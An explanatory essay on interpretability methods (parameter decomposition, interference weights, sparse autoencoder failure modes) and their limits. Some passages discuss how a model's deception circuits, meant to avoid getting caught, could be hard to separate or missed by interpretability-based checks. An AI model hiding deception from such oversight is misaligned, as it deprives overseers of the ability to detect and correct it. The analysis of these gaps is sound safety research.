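Parameter decomposition divides up the weights, so it can count parts smaller than a neuron. It also allows a stricter test of per-input sparsity. If a model uses few mechanisms on an input, researchers should be able to remove all the weights that belong to the other mechanisms, remove any subset of them, or halve them, without changing the output.

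### Splitting a matrix into pieces

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, measures how strongly its input points in one direction and multiplies a fixed vector by the result. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the fixed vector is (2, 1). For the input (1, 2), the strength is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so the output is (4.4, 2.2). The input (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the direction, so the output is zero.

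Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and there are infinitely many ways to choose them. A matrix with 768 rows never needs more than 768 pieces, but a decomposition can use more, just as a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues want the pieces to have four properties:

- Together, they add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible matter on any one input.
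- Any selection that includes those few reproduces the model's output.
- Each piece does as little as possible.

The first property alone is easy to achieve and shows nothing about the network. It is hard to find pieces that also have the second and third properties.

### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues published the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each of its components was as large as the whole network. For every input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then summed the k components with the highest estimates and trained this partial network to match the original. Other loss terms kept the sum of all components close to the original weights and made each component span few directions and few layers.

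APD recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, but one of them, the compressed computation model, probably doesn't compute in superposition after all.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identified three problems with APD. It needed too much memory, since every component was a full set of weights. It worked only for a narrow range of settings, and researchers had to choose k in advance, although the number of active mechanisms is what they want to find out. It also relied on gradients, which often give a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component.

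Their method, SPD, appeared in June 2025 and uses rank-one components that each belong to a single matrix, which saves a lot of memory. For the language model that researchers later decomposed, 38,912 components of the old kind would require storing about 1.1 trillion numbers, compared with 121 million for the same number of rank-one components.

SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with actual ablations. A small trained network predicts each piece's causal importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a mask

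m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between absent and whole, and one with an importance of 0.3 keeps at least 30% of its strength. Training adjusts the pieces and the predictions so that the masked network gives the same output as the original.

SPD could satisfy that requirement perfectly by predicting an importance of 1 for every piece, so it adds a minimality loss, which is the sum of the importance scores, each raised to a power. A piece keeps a high score only if turning it down would harm the output by more than the score adds to the minimality loss. This trade-off determines the number of active pieces, so nobody has to choose k. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones on which APD struggled.

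Random masks were too weak a test for language models. Suppose 5,000 supposedly unused pieces each raise a token's score slightly and another 5,000 each lower it. A random mask leaves each group with roughly half its total strength, so the effects nearly cancel. A mask that removed only the pieces that lower the score would change the output greatly, but random sampling would almost never produce one. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training with random masks alone gave decompositions that did worse than random guessing under some permitted masks.

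Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the 2026 version, searches for such masks. It starts from some setting of the masks, calculates how a small change to each one would affect the error, moves them all in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. The pieces then have to keep the output stable under these masks as well as random ones.

VPD also adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a piece's frequency of use. In a batch of 32,768 token positions, a piece that fully matters at half of them adds 7.0 to the penalty, while two pieces that each matter at a quarter add a total of 6.5. This favors splitting a piece that serves two unrelated mechanisms. The minimality loss alone doesn't favor the split, because the total number of uses stays the same.

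### Decomposing a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table of token vectors. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks. They counted a piece as in use if its average causal importance was above one millionth.

| Layer | Pieces in use | Active per token position | Share active |
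|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The average matrix therefore has between eight and nine active pieces, whereas an exact copy could need up to 768 pieces. This comparison doesn't depend on how many rarely used pieces the total includes.

However, 205 is the number of active rank-one pieces, not mechanisms. If every mechanism consisted of four pieces in different matrices, about 51 of about 2,500 mechanisms would be active. The share would still be 2.1%, but it would change if common mechanisms had more pieces than rare ones.

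Researchers haven't settled how to group the pieces into mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues mainly group pieces that matter at the same token positions, but acknowledge that this misses mechanisms whose parts work at different positions. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared that approach with grouping pieces by their effects on the output. Grouping pieces that are active together identified known mechanisms better, contrary to Mayner's prediction.

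The next test measures how well the model works when the masks remove or weaken the pieces with low importance. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the masked model's loss (lower is better) with the original model's loss at earlier points in its training. A figure of 10% in the last column means the masked model predicts text about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
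|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The two measures give different impressions because most of a model's improvement comes early in training. A loss of 2.94 corresponds to a perplexity of 18.9, compared with 15.0 for the original model. The increase is modest given that nearly 98% of the pieces are removed at each position, but it undoes most of the improvement from the last 88% of training.

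Restoring all the pieces with zero importance brings the loss back from 2.94 to 2.72, so together they contribute to the predictions. The random masks are consistent with this, since they leave those pieces at half strength on average and give a loss of 2.84, close to the midpoint. Individually, the pieces outside the 2.1% have too little effect to outweigh the penalty that the minimality loss puts on using them.

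### What a figure of 2.1% proves

The 2.1% figure proves little by itself, because the training procedure pushes it down with a minimality loss whose strength researchers choose. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too strong a loss gives few active pieces and a poor reconstruction, while too weak a loss leaves too many pieces active. The method could therefore have produced 1% or 5% for the same model. The evidence for sparsity is that the error was only 0.23 at 2.1%. A model that needed half its weights on every token should have given a far larger error or far more active pieces.

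Even a low error is convincing only if the method couldn't have achieved it in some other way. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could get an almost perfect loss using exactly the pieces marked as important if they trained on that loss. They chose not to, because the pieces could then reproduce the output without reflecting how the model computes it. In the extreme, a decomposition could store a separate answer for every training text. Requiring unimportant pieces to be removable in any combination rules this out, because restoring some of the unused answers would ruin the output.

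This requirement also seems to stop the method from splitting mechanisms into ever narrower pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times as many slots, the number of pieces that activated at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. The transcoders they tested, by contrast, used nearly all the latents they received.

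The comparison with transcoders shows that a low error can be misleading. VPD lost its advantage when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders to preserve the model's final predictions, as VPD does. With 16 active latents per layer, one type of transcoder increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD in the same test.

But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions of their training. Each was trained on activations from the intact model. When the researchers replaced all the MLP blocks in sequence, so that each transcoder received the errors of earlier ones, the loss increased by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on activations with such errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, and they increased the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 when they received clean activations. VPD increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every arrangement.

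VPD therefore doesn't always give the most accurate short description, but its description depends less on the test. Its pieces are parts of the original matrices and feed into the original neurons, whereas a transcoder is a new network that can learn a different way to produce the output.

It is less clear that VPD's pieces are the one correct set of mechanisms in the model. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each piece to its closest counterpart, the average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical. Untrained pieces scored 0.01, so the runs found some common structure. But most pieces had no close match, and ordinary transcoders were far more consistent. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. In that case, each decomposition could have a small active set, with no single set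 being the correct one.

A useful control would be to run the same method on networks built to work densely. If it also gave 2% with a similar error for those networks, the result for the language model would mean little. Heap and colleagues' experiments with random networks showed why such controls matter for sparse autoencoders.

### Six pieces for one pronoun

Removing all the unimportant pieces at once tests only one of the permitted combinations, and a case study by Bushnaq and colleagues shows how much this can hide. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that would predict "her" after "The princess lost" when they removed everything else. Six pieces were enough, but they gave "her" a probability of 89.5%, compared with 58.6% in the original model.

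The six pieces form two plausible paths. One carries the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost", and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost". By the standard of many circuit studies, this would look like an explanation of the prediction.

The researchers then kept the six pieces and searched for the worst way to restore or weaken the others, which brought the probability of "her" below 0.05%. The six pieces support the right answer, but they don't suppress computations elsewhere in the model that support different answers. When the researchers removed all the other pieces, they removed those computations too, so fairly weak support for the right answer was enough for the model to predict it.

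When they required the prediction to survive adversarial masks from the start, the smallest set they found had 150 pieces, 25 times as many. Even this set didn't fully meet the requirement, because the worst masks still reduced the probability to 44.3%. The corresponding set for "The prince lost his" had 160 pieces. It included 95 of the princess set's 150 pieces at the same positions, so most of what the prediction depends on is not specific to princesses.

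The same thing happened with brackets. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 54.7%. When the researchers removed the relevant output pieces of one attention layer from the original model, the probability fell to 1.5%, so those pieces matter. But with the rest of the model stripped away, removing them left the probability at almost 100%. A researcher who used only the second test would have concluded that the layer was unnecessary.

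These examples weaken some of the evidence for very small circuits, including the neuron experiments that fixed everything outside a chosen set at its average. The problem may be less severe in these experiments because averages preserve more of the background than complete removal does, but they still test only one setting of the parts outside the circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects much of the research on finding subnetworks.

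### The worst combination

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the whole decomposition by measuring how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original model's as they gave the adversarial search more steps. The search could change only the pieces, or parts of pieces, that the method had marked as unimportant.

| Search steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
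| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A score of zero would mean identical predictions. In the usual form of this measure, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8. With 160 steps or more, the search makes the model much worse than that uniform guesser, so some combinations of supposedly unused pieces strongly affect its predictions.

The authors reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In the hand-built networks of *Circuits in Superposition*, the noise from inactive circuits stays small because most of it cancels. An unrestricted search could remove the inactive circuits whose noise is negative and keep only those with positive noise. The output would then change drastically, even though the network was not using any of those circuits.

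A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each of the 9,767 inactive pieces shifts a token's score by 0.01, up or down at random. With all of them in place, the total shift is typically about √9,767 × 0.01, or 1. If the search removes only the pieces that lower the score, about 4,900 remain and together raise it by about 49. The total shift is then about 50 times as large, even though each remaining piece has the same effect as before.

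The strictest version of per-input sparsity is therefore false even for networks designed to be sparse. A more reasonable claim is that the unused pieces can be removed in any combination, unless someone chose that combination specifically to exploit the noise on that input. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of erasing a model's knowledge of biology. The editor would remove pieces that matter in biological texts and want the model to behave normally elsewhere. There is no reason to expect those pieces to line up with the noise in a text about football. If they did by chance, the edited model would fail on that text and work on most others.

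They apply this idea in their evaluation by making the search use the same mask setting for every text in a batch. A setting that exploits the noise in one text should mostly fail on the others, so the search has to find faults that affect many texts.

However, the divergences in the table already come from this restricted search, with a batch of 128 texts, so noise on individual texts can't easily explain the whole increase to 40.2. The search adjusts thousands of masks and may still fit some of the noise in 128 texts at once, but part of the damage probably comes from pieces that the method wrongly marked as unimportant. Applying the same masks to new texts would help to separate the two explanations, because masks that merely fit noise should lose most of their effect.

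Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and that they don't know how much robustness to require. They suggest deciding this based on which ablations people would actually perform. The test would then depend on the purpose of the ablations, much as the count depends on the tolerance.

The researchers tested one such change on a piece that is active mainly on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They rewrote its output so that the model would continue with "o", giving a surprised face. The edit worked, and across the whole dataset it disturbed other predictions less than a standard fine-tuning method trained on ten examples. With 947 examples, fine-tuning did better on every measure. They chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces, so the experiment shows only that some pieces are separable.

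### Interference weights

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) at Anthropic, describes the same kind of leftover effect in terms of features. It studies virtual weights, which give the strength of the connection between features in two different places, found by multiplying all the matrices in between. If the features overlap in a narrow layer, almost every pair has some connection, whether or not it is useful to the network. The paper calls the useless or harmful connections interference weights.

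One of their toy networks passes 100 features through 20 dimensions and has to return each feature unchanged. Ideally, only the 100 weights that connect a feature to itself would be nonzero, but 20 dimensions are too few to make the other 9,900, the interference weights, all zero. When the researchers trained two such networks from different starting points, the 100 useful weights were large in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

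Separating useful weights from noise may be harder than that agreement between networks would imply. In a more realistic toy network, useful and useless weights overlapped in size, so ignoring all small weights wouldn't cleanly separate them. Olah and colleagues suggest that a model's real computations may be understandable only if researchers can ignore interference. They consider this plausible for alignment work but aren't fully convinced, and they call the whole note preliminary.

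Their account supports the authors' reply on adversarial masks, since it gives an independent reason to expect a trained network to contain many connections that harm its performance. It also suggests a limit to that reply. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If so, interference can determine the output on some inputs, and an explanation that leaves it out will miss those failures.

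*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) extended the work to a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Turner, Wu and Batson wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs. They measured how much each weight changes the predictions and, for a sample of weights, whether it makes them better or worse.

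The clearest case of interference involves the token "IN". The largest weight on its direct path to the output promotes "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse, but the effect is rarely large because other parts of the model reliably counteract it. A researcher who assumed that the largest weights show what the model has learned would be badly misled here.

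Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect increased the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% increased it by 0.07. This confirms that most virtual weights hardly matter. But the remaining 15% still amount to about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights slightly improved predictions on average. There was also no gap between effective and ineffective weights to determine where the cutoff should be.

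The Transformer Circuits Thread article therefore describes the model as still dense in these units. This doesn't contradict the 2.1% from VPD. The researchers removed the same weights on every input, so any weight useful on rare tokens had to stay. They also expect that better units would give a sparser description.

Removing a single virtual weight has no equivalent in the original model, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that thousands of other virtual weights share, whereas removing a VPD piece changes the actual matrix and always leaves a network of the original kind. VPD therefore tests more directly whether one can remove unused weights, but only if the weights divide into pieces that match the mechanisms.

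### Larger models

The 2.1% figure comes from a small model and may not apply to larger ones. Earlier researchers applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 Small, without the adversarial checks. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories. Mayner's clustering experiment used the same 67-million-parameter model as the main study.

The method takes a lot of compute. Training the language model took about 52 billion tokens, and decomposing it took another 13 billion. Each step of the decomposition also has to run the original model and masked versions of it, and update the adversarial masks several times. The network that predicts causal importance is itself a transformer, with a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide compared with the model's 768. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this network to grow with the model, and deeper models may also need a longer adversarial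 search.

If pieces of weights follow the pattern that Szatkowski and colleagues found for neurons, a decomposition of a larger model would have more active pieces, but they would make up less than 2.1% of all its pieces. But a larger model may also pack more mechanisms into the same weights, which would increase interference and make the unused pieces harder to remove.

### Whether weights are a sum of mechanisms

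All three versions of parameter decomposition assume that a network's weights are a sum of parts, each of which can carry out its own mechanism without the others. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, has questioned this assumption. One example is a network that stores three features in two dimensions, spaced 120 degrees apart, and multiplies all of them by 5. The network can do this with a single 2 × 2 matrix that multiplies everything by 5.

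Suppose we split this matrix into three pieces, one per feature, each of which reads its own feature's direction and writes it back five times as large. Because the directions overlap, the three pieces add up to a matrix that multiplies everything by 7.5 instead of 5. Shrinking each piece to two thirds of its size corrects the sum, but a feature's own piece then multiplies it by only 3.33. The other two pieces supply the missing 1.67, so neither of them can be removed, even when its own feature is absent.

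Heimersheim concludes that the matrix is best described as one component that serves all three features, and APD would treat it the same way. Olah and colleagues give a simpler case, in which one dimension represents two features, one with positive numbers and the other with negative numbers. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4, so the shared weight is more like the larger of the two required weights than their sum. They accept that this could be called a single component, but find that less natural when features share only some of their weights.

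Removing weights that seem unused can also switch off a neuron that another mechanism needs. Suppose a ReLU neuron subtracts 1 from its total input, and several other mechanisms together normally contribute exactly 1. If a mechanism sends the neuron a signal of 0.5, the neuron outputs 0.5. If someone removes the other mechanisms' weights, the total becomes −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0. The mechanism works only with the others in place, so either they count as active too or the decomposition has an error.

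The best argument for the assumption is that the hand-built networks in *Circuits in Superposition* satisfy it, since each of their weight matrices is a sum of one piece per circuit. But when Heimersheim raised the objection, nobody knew of a trained network that worked this way. It could also be possible to remove each mechanism from a network by changing its weights, even though the changes for different mechanisms can't simply be added together.

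VPD's pieces add up almost exactly to the language model's weights, but this doesn't answer the objection, because any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces. The relevant evidence is how well the model works after the masks remove some of the pieces. The error is modest under random masks, which suggests that many of the pieces are close to independent, but the model's performance collapses under a long adversarial search, which suggests that others aren't.

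A poor result from parameter decomposition could therefore mean that the model uses many mechanisms at once, or that it uses only a few whose weights can't be separated. In the network with three features, even if only one feature is present at a time, the component that serves all three would count as active on every input that contains any of them.

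## What follows for methods that look for the fewest parts

Heimersheim's example of three features in two dimensions shows how one component can appear active often even if each feature it helps represent is rare. A method with a minimality prior can also make the opposite error, reporting few active parts when many mechanisms are active. Some of these errors occur only if per-input sparsity is false, but others occur in sparse networks too, because a description with fewer parts isn't always more accurate.

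### Mechanisms that act on nearly every input

Suppose mechanism A acts on every input and mechanism B on 90% of them. A decomposition that keeps the two apart uses 1.9 parts per input on average. Another decomposition could contain two mixtures instead:

P = 0.7A + 0.2B

Q = 0.3A + 0.8B

P and Q also add up to A + B, so the network's weights stay the same. But each mixture contains some of A, so every input requires both P and Q, and the count is 2.0. The correct decomposition's count is only 0.1 lower, and a slightly lower reconstruction error could outweigh that difference. If B acts on only 1% of inputs, the count is 1.01 with A and B separate and still 2.0 with them mixed, which is a strong reason to separate them.

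In general, the advantage of keeping two mechanisms separate equals the share of inputs on which exactly one of them acts. If both act on every input, the advantage is zero, and almost any two mixtures of them give the same count as the true pair. The method would return one of these infinitely many pairs, with no way to identify the true one.

This would do the most harm if the mechanisms people most need to find are in constant use. A commenter on the forum post about VPD by Bushnaq and colleagues guessed that the most important circuits to interpret are useful on many tokens. Circuits for a deceptive character trying not to get caught might matter on one token in 10,000 during pretraining, when a model learns from general text. But if they produced dangerous deception in the finished model, they would be active far more often after post-training, the later stage that turns the model into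 an assistant.

The reply was that VPD can find mechanisms in constant use. In one attention layer, it captured the general tendency to attend to the previous token with just two rank-one pieces, both of which the model uses on nearly every token. The method would have trouble if a layer had many circuits that all act at every position of every text. If circuits are idle some of the time, separating them lowers the training loss, so it should be possible in theory, except, according to a footnote, when the circuits always act at the same times. The reply left open whether the optimization would separate two very common circuits in practice.

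That exception also covers rare mechanisms. Two mechanisms that act on the same 1% of inputs add an average of 0.02 active parts per input, whether or not the parts mix them. A deception circuit could therefore be hard to separate, however often it acts, because it might always act together with something else, such as the circuits that keep an assistant's tone consistent. Adding texts on which only one of them acts would help to separate them, but researchers who don't yet know what a circuit does may not know which texts to add.

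### Too few active latents

Autoencoders can mix features for a different reason. Suppose that feature B is present half the time when feature A is, and that the limit on active latents allows only one. A latent that writes A alone has a squared error of 1 when B is present and 0 when it is absent, for an average of 0.5. A latent that writes A plus half of B always has a squared error of 0.25, because it is off by half of B in both cases. Training therefore favours the mixed latent, although the data never contain A with half of B.

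Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrated this with five artificial features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first tended to appear with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started another autoencoder from the correct latents but with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from them. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents took on a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of a "Harry Potter" feature because the two topics rarely occur together.

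Researchers usually compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, but this doesn't reveal the problem. In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 of them active at once, an autoencoder limited to an L0 of 5 reached an error of 2.73. The correct set of latents had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so anyone choosing by error would reject it. Setting L0 too low affected every latent, while many were still right when it was too high.

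Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used two indirect measures. One was how much the latents' directions overlap, since latents that mix some of the same features point in similar directions. The other was how well a few latents could identify known properties of text. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, both measures suggested an L0 of around 200, whereas many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The overlap measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one.

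The result shows that assuming a little too much sparsity can spoil the units themselves. It isn't evidence against per-input sparsity, because an L0 of 200 is still only 0.6% of the 32,768 latents in these autoencoders. The method also assumes that a definite number of features is active. If the features' contributions shrink gradually, as in the 1/k network, every L0 is too low for some of them.

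An autoencoder also mixes correlated features if it has too few latents in total. In one experiment in *Feature Hedging* (2025), a single latent had to represent two features, the second of which appeared only with the first. The latent's similarity to the second feature was about a quarter of its similarity to the first.

Giving the second feature its own latent leads to another distortion, called feature absorption. Cao and colleagues give the example of one latent for female names and another for the name "Lily". Both should fire on "Lily". But if the "Lily" latent also adds the direction for female names, the reconstruction is just as good with only that latent active. The general latent then ends up representing female names except "Lily".

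*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the training loss when one feature appears only with another, and reports the same pattern in real autoencoders' latents for a word's first letter. Absorption doesn't require the network to be dense, since it lets the autoencoder use one fewer latent wherever a general feature has a common special case. It also makes L0 underestimate how many features are present. Gaps in what a latent detects are a worse problem for monitoring than this undercount. A latent that seems to track false statements in general could fail to activate on one common kind, and its average score might hardly show the failure.

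### Explanations that only match the output

A decomposition that stores a separate answer for every training text satisfies a minimality prior perfectly but explains nothing, since one can build it without looking inside the network. In the version Bushnaq and colleagues construct, each answer is a component that counts as important only on its own input. One further component, which never counts as important, makes the components sum to the original weights. Only one component is active on each training text, and the error is zero.

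A network with one weight shows how the stricter removal test excludes this. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 3 and the training data contain three inputs. The three invented components each multiply by 3, and the fourth multiplies by −6, so they add up to 3. On the first input, only the first component is supposed to matter, so any choice of the others should give the same result:

| Components kept on the first input | Input multiplied by |
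|---|---|
| First only | 3 |
| All four | 3 |
| First and second | 6 |
| First and fourth | −3 |

This decomposition would pass a test that removes all the unimportant parts together or one that keeps everything, and would fail only if the test removed some but not all of them. The invented components contain three copies of one general operation, and the copies interfere unless something cancels them. To pass all these tests, a decomposition has to store the shared operation once and mark it as important on all three inputs.

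The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the first input and another set explains the second, a network with both sets should handle both inputs. Here, a network with the first two components multiplies both inputs by 6. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single outputs in this way to explain the whole model. But their decomposition fails under a long adversarial search, and they say it is unclear whether it is robust enough for this.

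Something like the lookup table can also arise in ordinary training. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. By default, the transcoders learned the right method, with separate latents for positive and negative values. Olah then made one list, with a 1 in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a latent that detects this list and outputs the whole answer, and it adjusted the three ordinary latents so that they no longer fired on it. This reduced the number of active latents on the repeated list from three to one, even though the original layer processes that list like any other. The effect grew with more repetition and with a stronger sparsity penalty.

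Olah proposes to fix this by comparing how the outputs of the true layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the inputs. In the true layer, raising the first number changes only the first output. In the transcoder, it also changes the second and third, because the memorized latent produces all three together. Penalizing this difference removed the memorized latent in the toy case. But Olah expects that the responses should not match perfectly in real models, since part of a real model's response comes from interference, and describes the note as very preliminary.

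Transcoders that write to several layers can shorten an explanation in another way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model of logical operations, these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which reproduces the model's behaviour but leaves out the intermediate steps.

Searching for a small circuit can even produce an explanation of something the model doesn't do. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested a pruning method on prompts such as "when Rita went to the store," which the model should continue with "she". A circuit of about 10 nodes (neurons and similar small units) was enough for this task. Drori then used the method to look for a circuit that outputs "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, which the model doesn't do. The method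 found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, by choosing which parts of the model to switch off.

The real task needed fewer nodes than the nonsense one, so a circuit's size carries some information. But finding a small circuit that works isn't enough to show that the model uses it. In another of Drori's tests, the circuit had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the pruning data always paired a man's name with a woman's. The model itself also handled same-gender pairs, giving the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the pruned circuits scored close to zero on those pairs, as they would if they chose the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender.

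### Small contributors

Drori's work also shows how pruning can hide the loss of many small contributions, because the model divides the residual stream by its size just before the output. Suppose that in the full model, many nodes together add 10 units toward the right answer, and the stream has a size of 50. A pruned model might keep a few nodes that together add 1 unit, in a stream of size 5. Both ratios are 0.2, so the right answer scores equally well even though nine tenths of the contribution to it is gone. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits needed for the same accuracy were much larger.

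Leaving out small contributors may be harmless when someone wants the main reason for one output. It matters more when someone claims to have checked a model and found nothing dangerous, because that claim covers everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a harmful mechanism matters on one token in 10,000, the rate the commenter on VPD suggested for deception in pretraining, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.0005. Keeping only the important pieces in VPD's decomposition raises the average loss by 0.23, which is 460 times as much, so no one could tell from the average error whether the decomposition had missed this mechanism.

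Researchers can't simply sort the leftover parts by size. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), removing single weights changed the loss by amounts ranging from above 10⁻³ to below 10⁻⁶ in all four models tested. In the Transformer Circuits Thread article on the one-layer transformer, for example, researchers split the prediction that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" into contributions from separate paths, but they couldn't tell which weights are useful in some context and which are noise that does little harm.

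If most of what an explanation omits is such noise, a nearly complete account may still be possible. The earlier Transformer Circuits Thread note on interference weights says this may be the pivotal question for analysing a whole model. For safety, it would be enough if the mechanisms that matter stood out from the noise, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Counting bits instead of parts

One remedy is to minimize the length of the whole description rather than the number of active parts. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a model's activations to a friend in two parts, first the active latents for each token and then the decoder that rebuilds the activations from them. Both parts count towards the length, but the decoder's share doesn't grow with the amount of text. For each active latent, the first part has to state its value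 and which latent it is. With B bits per value and D latents in the dictionary, its length per token is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For a public GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but the formula gives about 2,006 bits for it, so the lowest count doesn't give the shortest description. The paper reports 13,993 bits for this dictionary, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in brackets instead of adding them, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The autoencoder's advantage is somewhat overstated, because it loses 7% of the variance while the other two methods lose nothing.

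Counting bits instead of active mechanisms also removes the false saving from merging. In the earlier example, 20 mechanisms are each active on a random half of inputs, so stating which ones are active takes 20 bits. Replacing them with one merged mechanism for each combination reduces the average number active from 10 to 1, but naming one of the 2²⁰ combinations still takes 20 bits, and the dictionary grows from 20 entries to 2²⁰.

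Whether a combination deserves its own latent then depends on how often it occurs. Suppose two features are either on or off, and each is present on 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can use two latents, or three that never fire together, one of them for the combination:

| Inputs with both features | L0 with two latents | L0 with three | Bits with two latents | Bits with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
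| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% (nearly always together) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The third latent always lowers L0, but it shortens the description only when the features are strongly correlated. Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. The sparsest autoencoders learned latents that resembled whole digits, the densest learned small fragments, and those with the shortest descriptions learned pen strokes that appear in several digits.

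This approach may also help with absorption. If the latents form a tree in which "Lily" can be active only when "female name" is, the message needs to include information about "Lily" only when "female name" is active. Keeping both latents active then requires a shorter message than it would without the tree. Cao and colleagues designed their tree-shaped autoencoder with a similar aim.

The remedy doesn't separate two mechanisms that always act together, since sending two mixed values takes as many bits as sending two separate ones. It also does little to limit the total number of parts, which is what Gibson cares about. The decoder for the GPT-2 autoencoder takes about 134 million bits at the same precision, as many as the messages for about 96,000 tokens, so over a billion tokens it adds almost nothing to the total. Researchers also have to compare autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction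 error, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say makes the method hard to use for choosing L0.

These methods also differ in what they describe. Autoencoders give short descriptions of activations, and VPD gives short descriptions of the weights in use. Bushnaq and colleagues say they ultimately want a short description of the computation, and that the description length of the weights is only a proxy for this.

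### Treating frequent mechanisms differently

VPD's penalty on frequently used pieces is a partial step in the same direction. Bushnaq and colleagues motivate it by the precision needed to store each piece. A rounding error in a piece does damage every time the model uses that piece, so pieces used more often need to be stored more precisely. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a piece used 1,000 times as often needs about five more bits per number.

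The penalty matters because a count of parts can fail even when mechanisms are rare. In one theoretical construction, a network with layers 21 neurons wide runs 64 circuits, only one of which is active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons, so the weights of all eight add up to a single rank-one piece. The minimality loss alone doesn't favor separating them. Splitting the piece into eight, each used an eighth as often, lowers VPD's penalty by about 3 for each use of the original piece. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in some decompositions, where a piece seemed to do two unrelated jobs depending on whether the activations pointed along its direction or against it.

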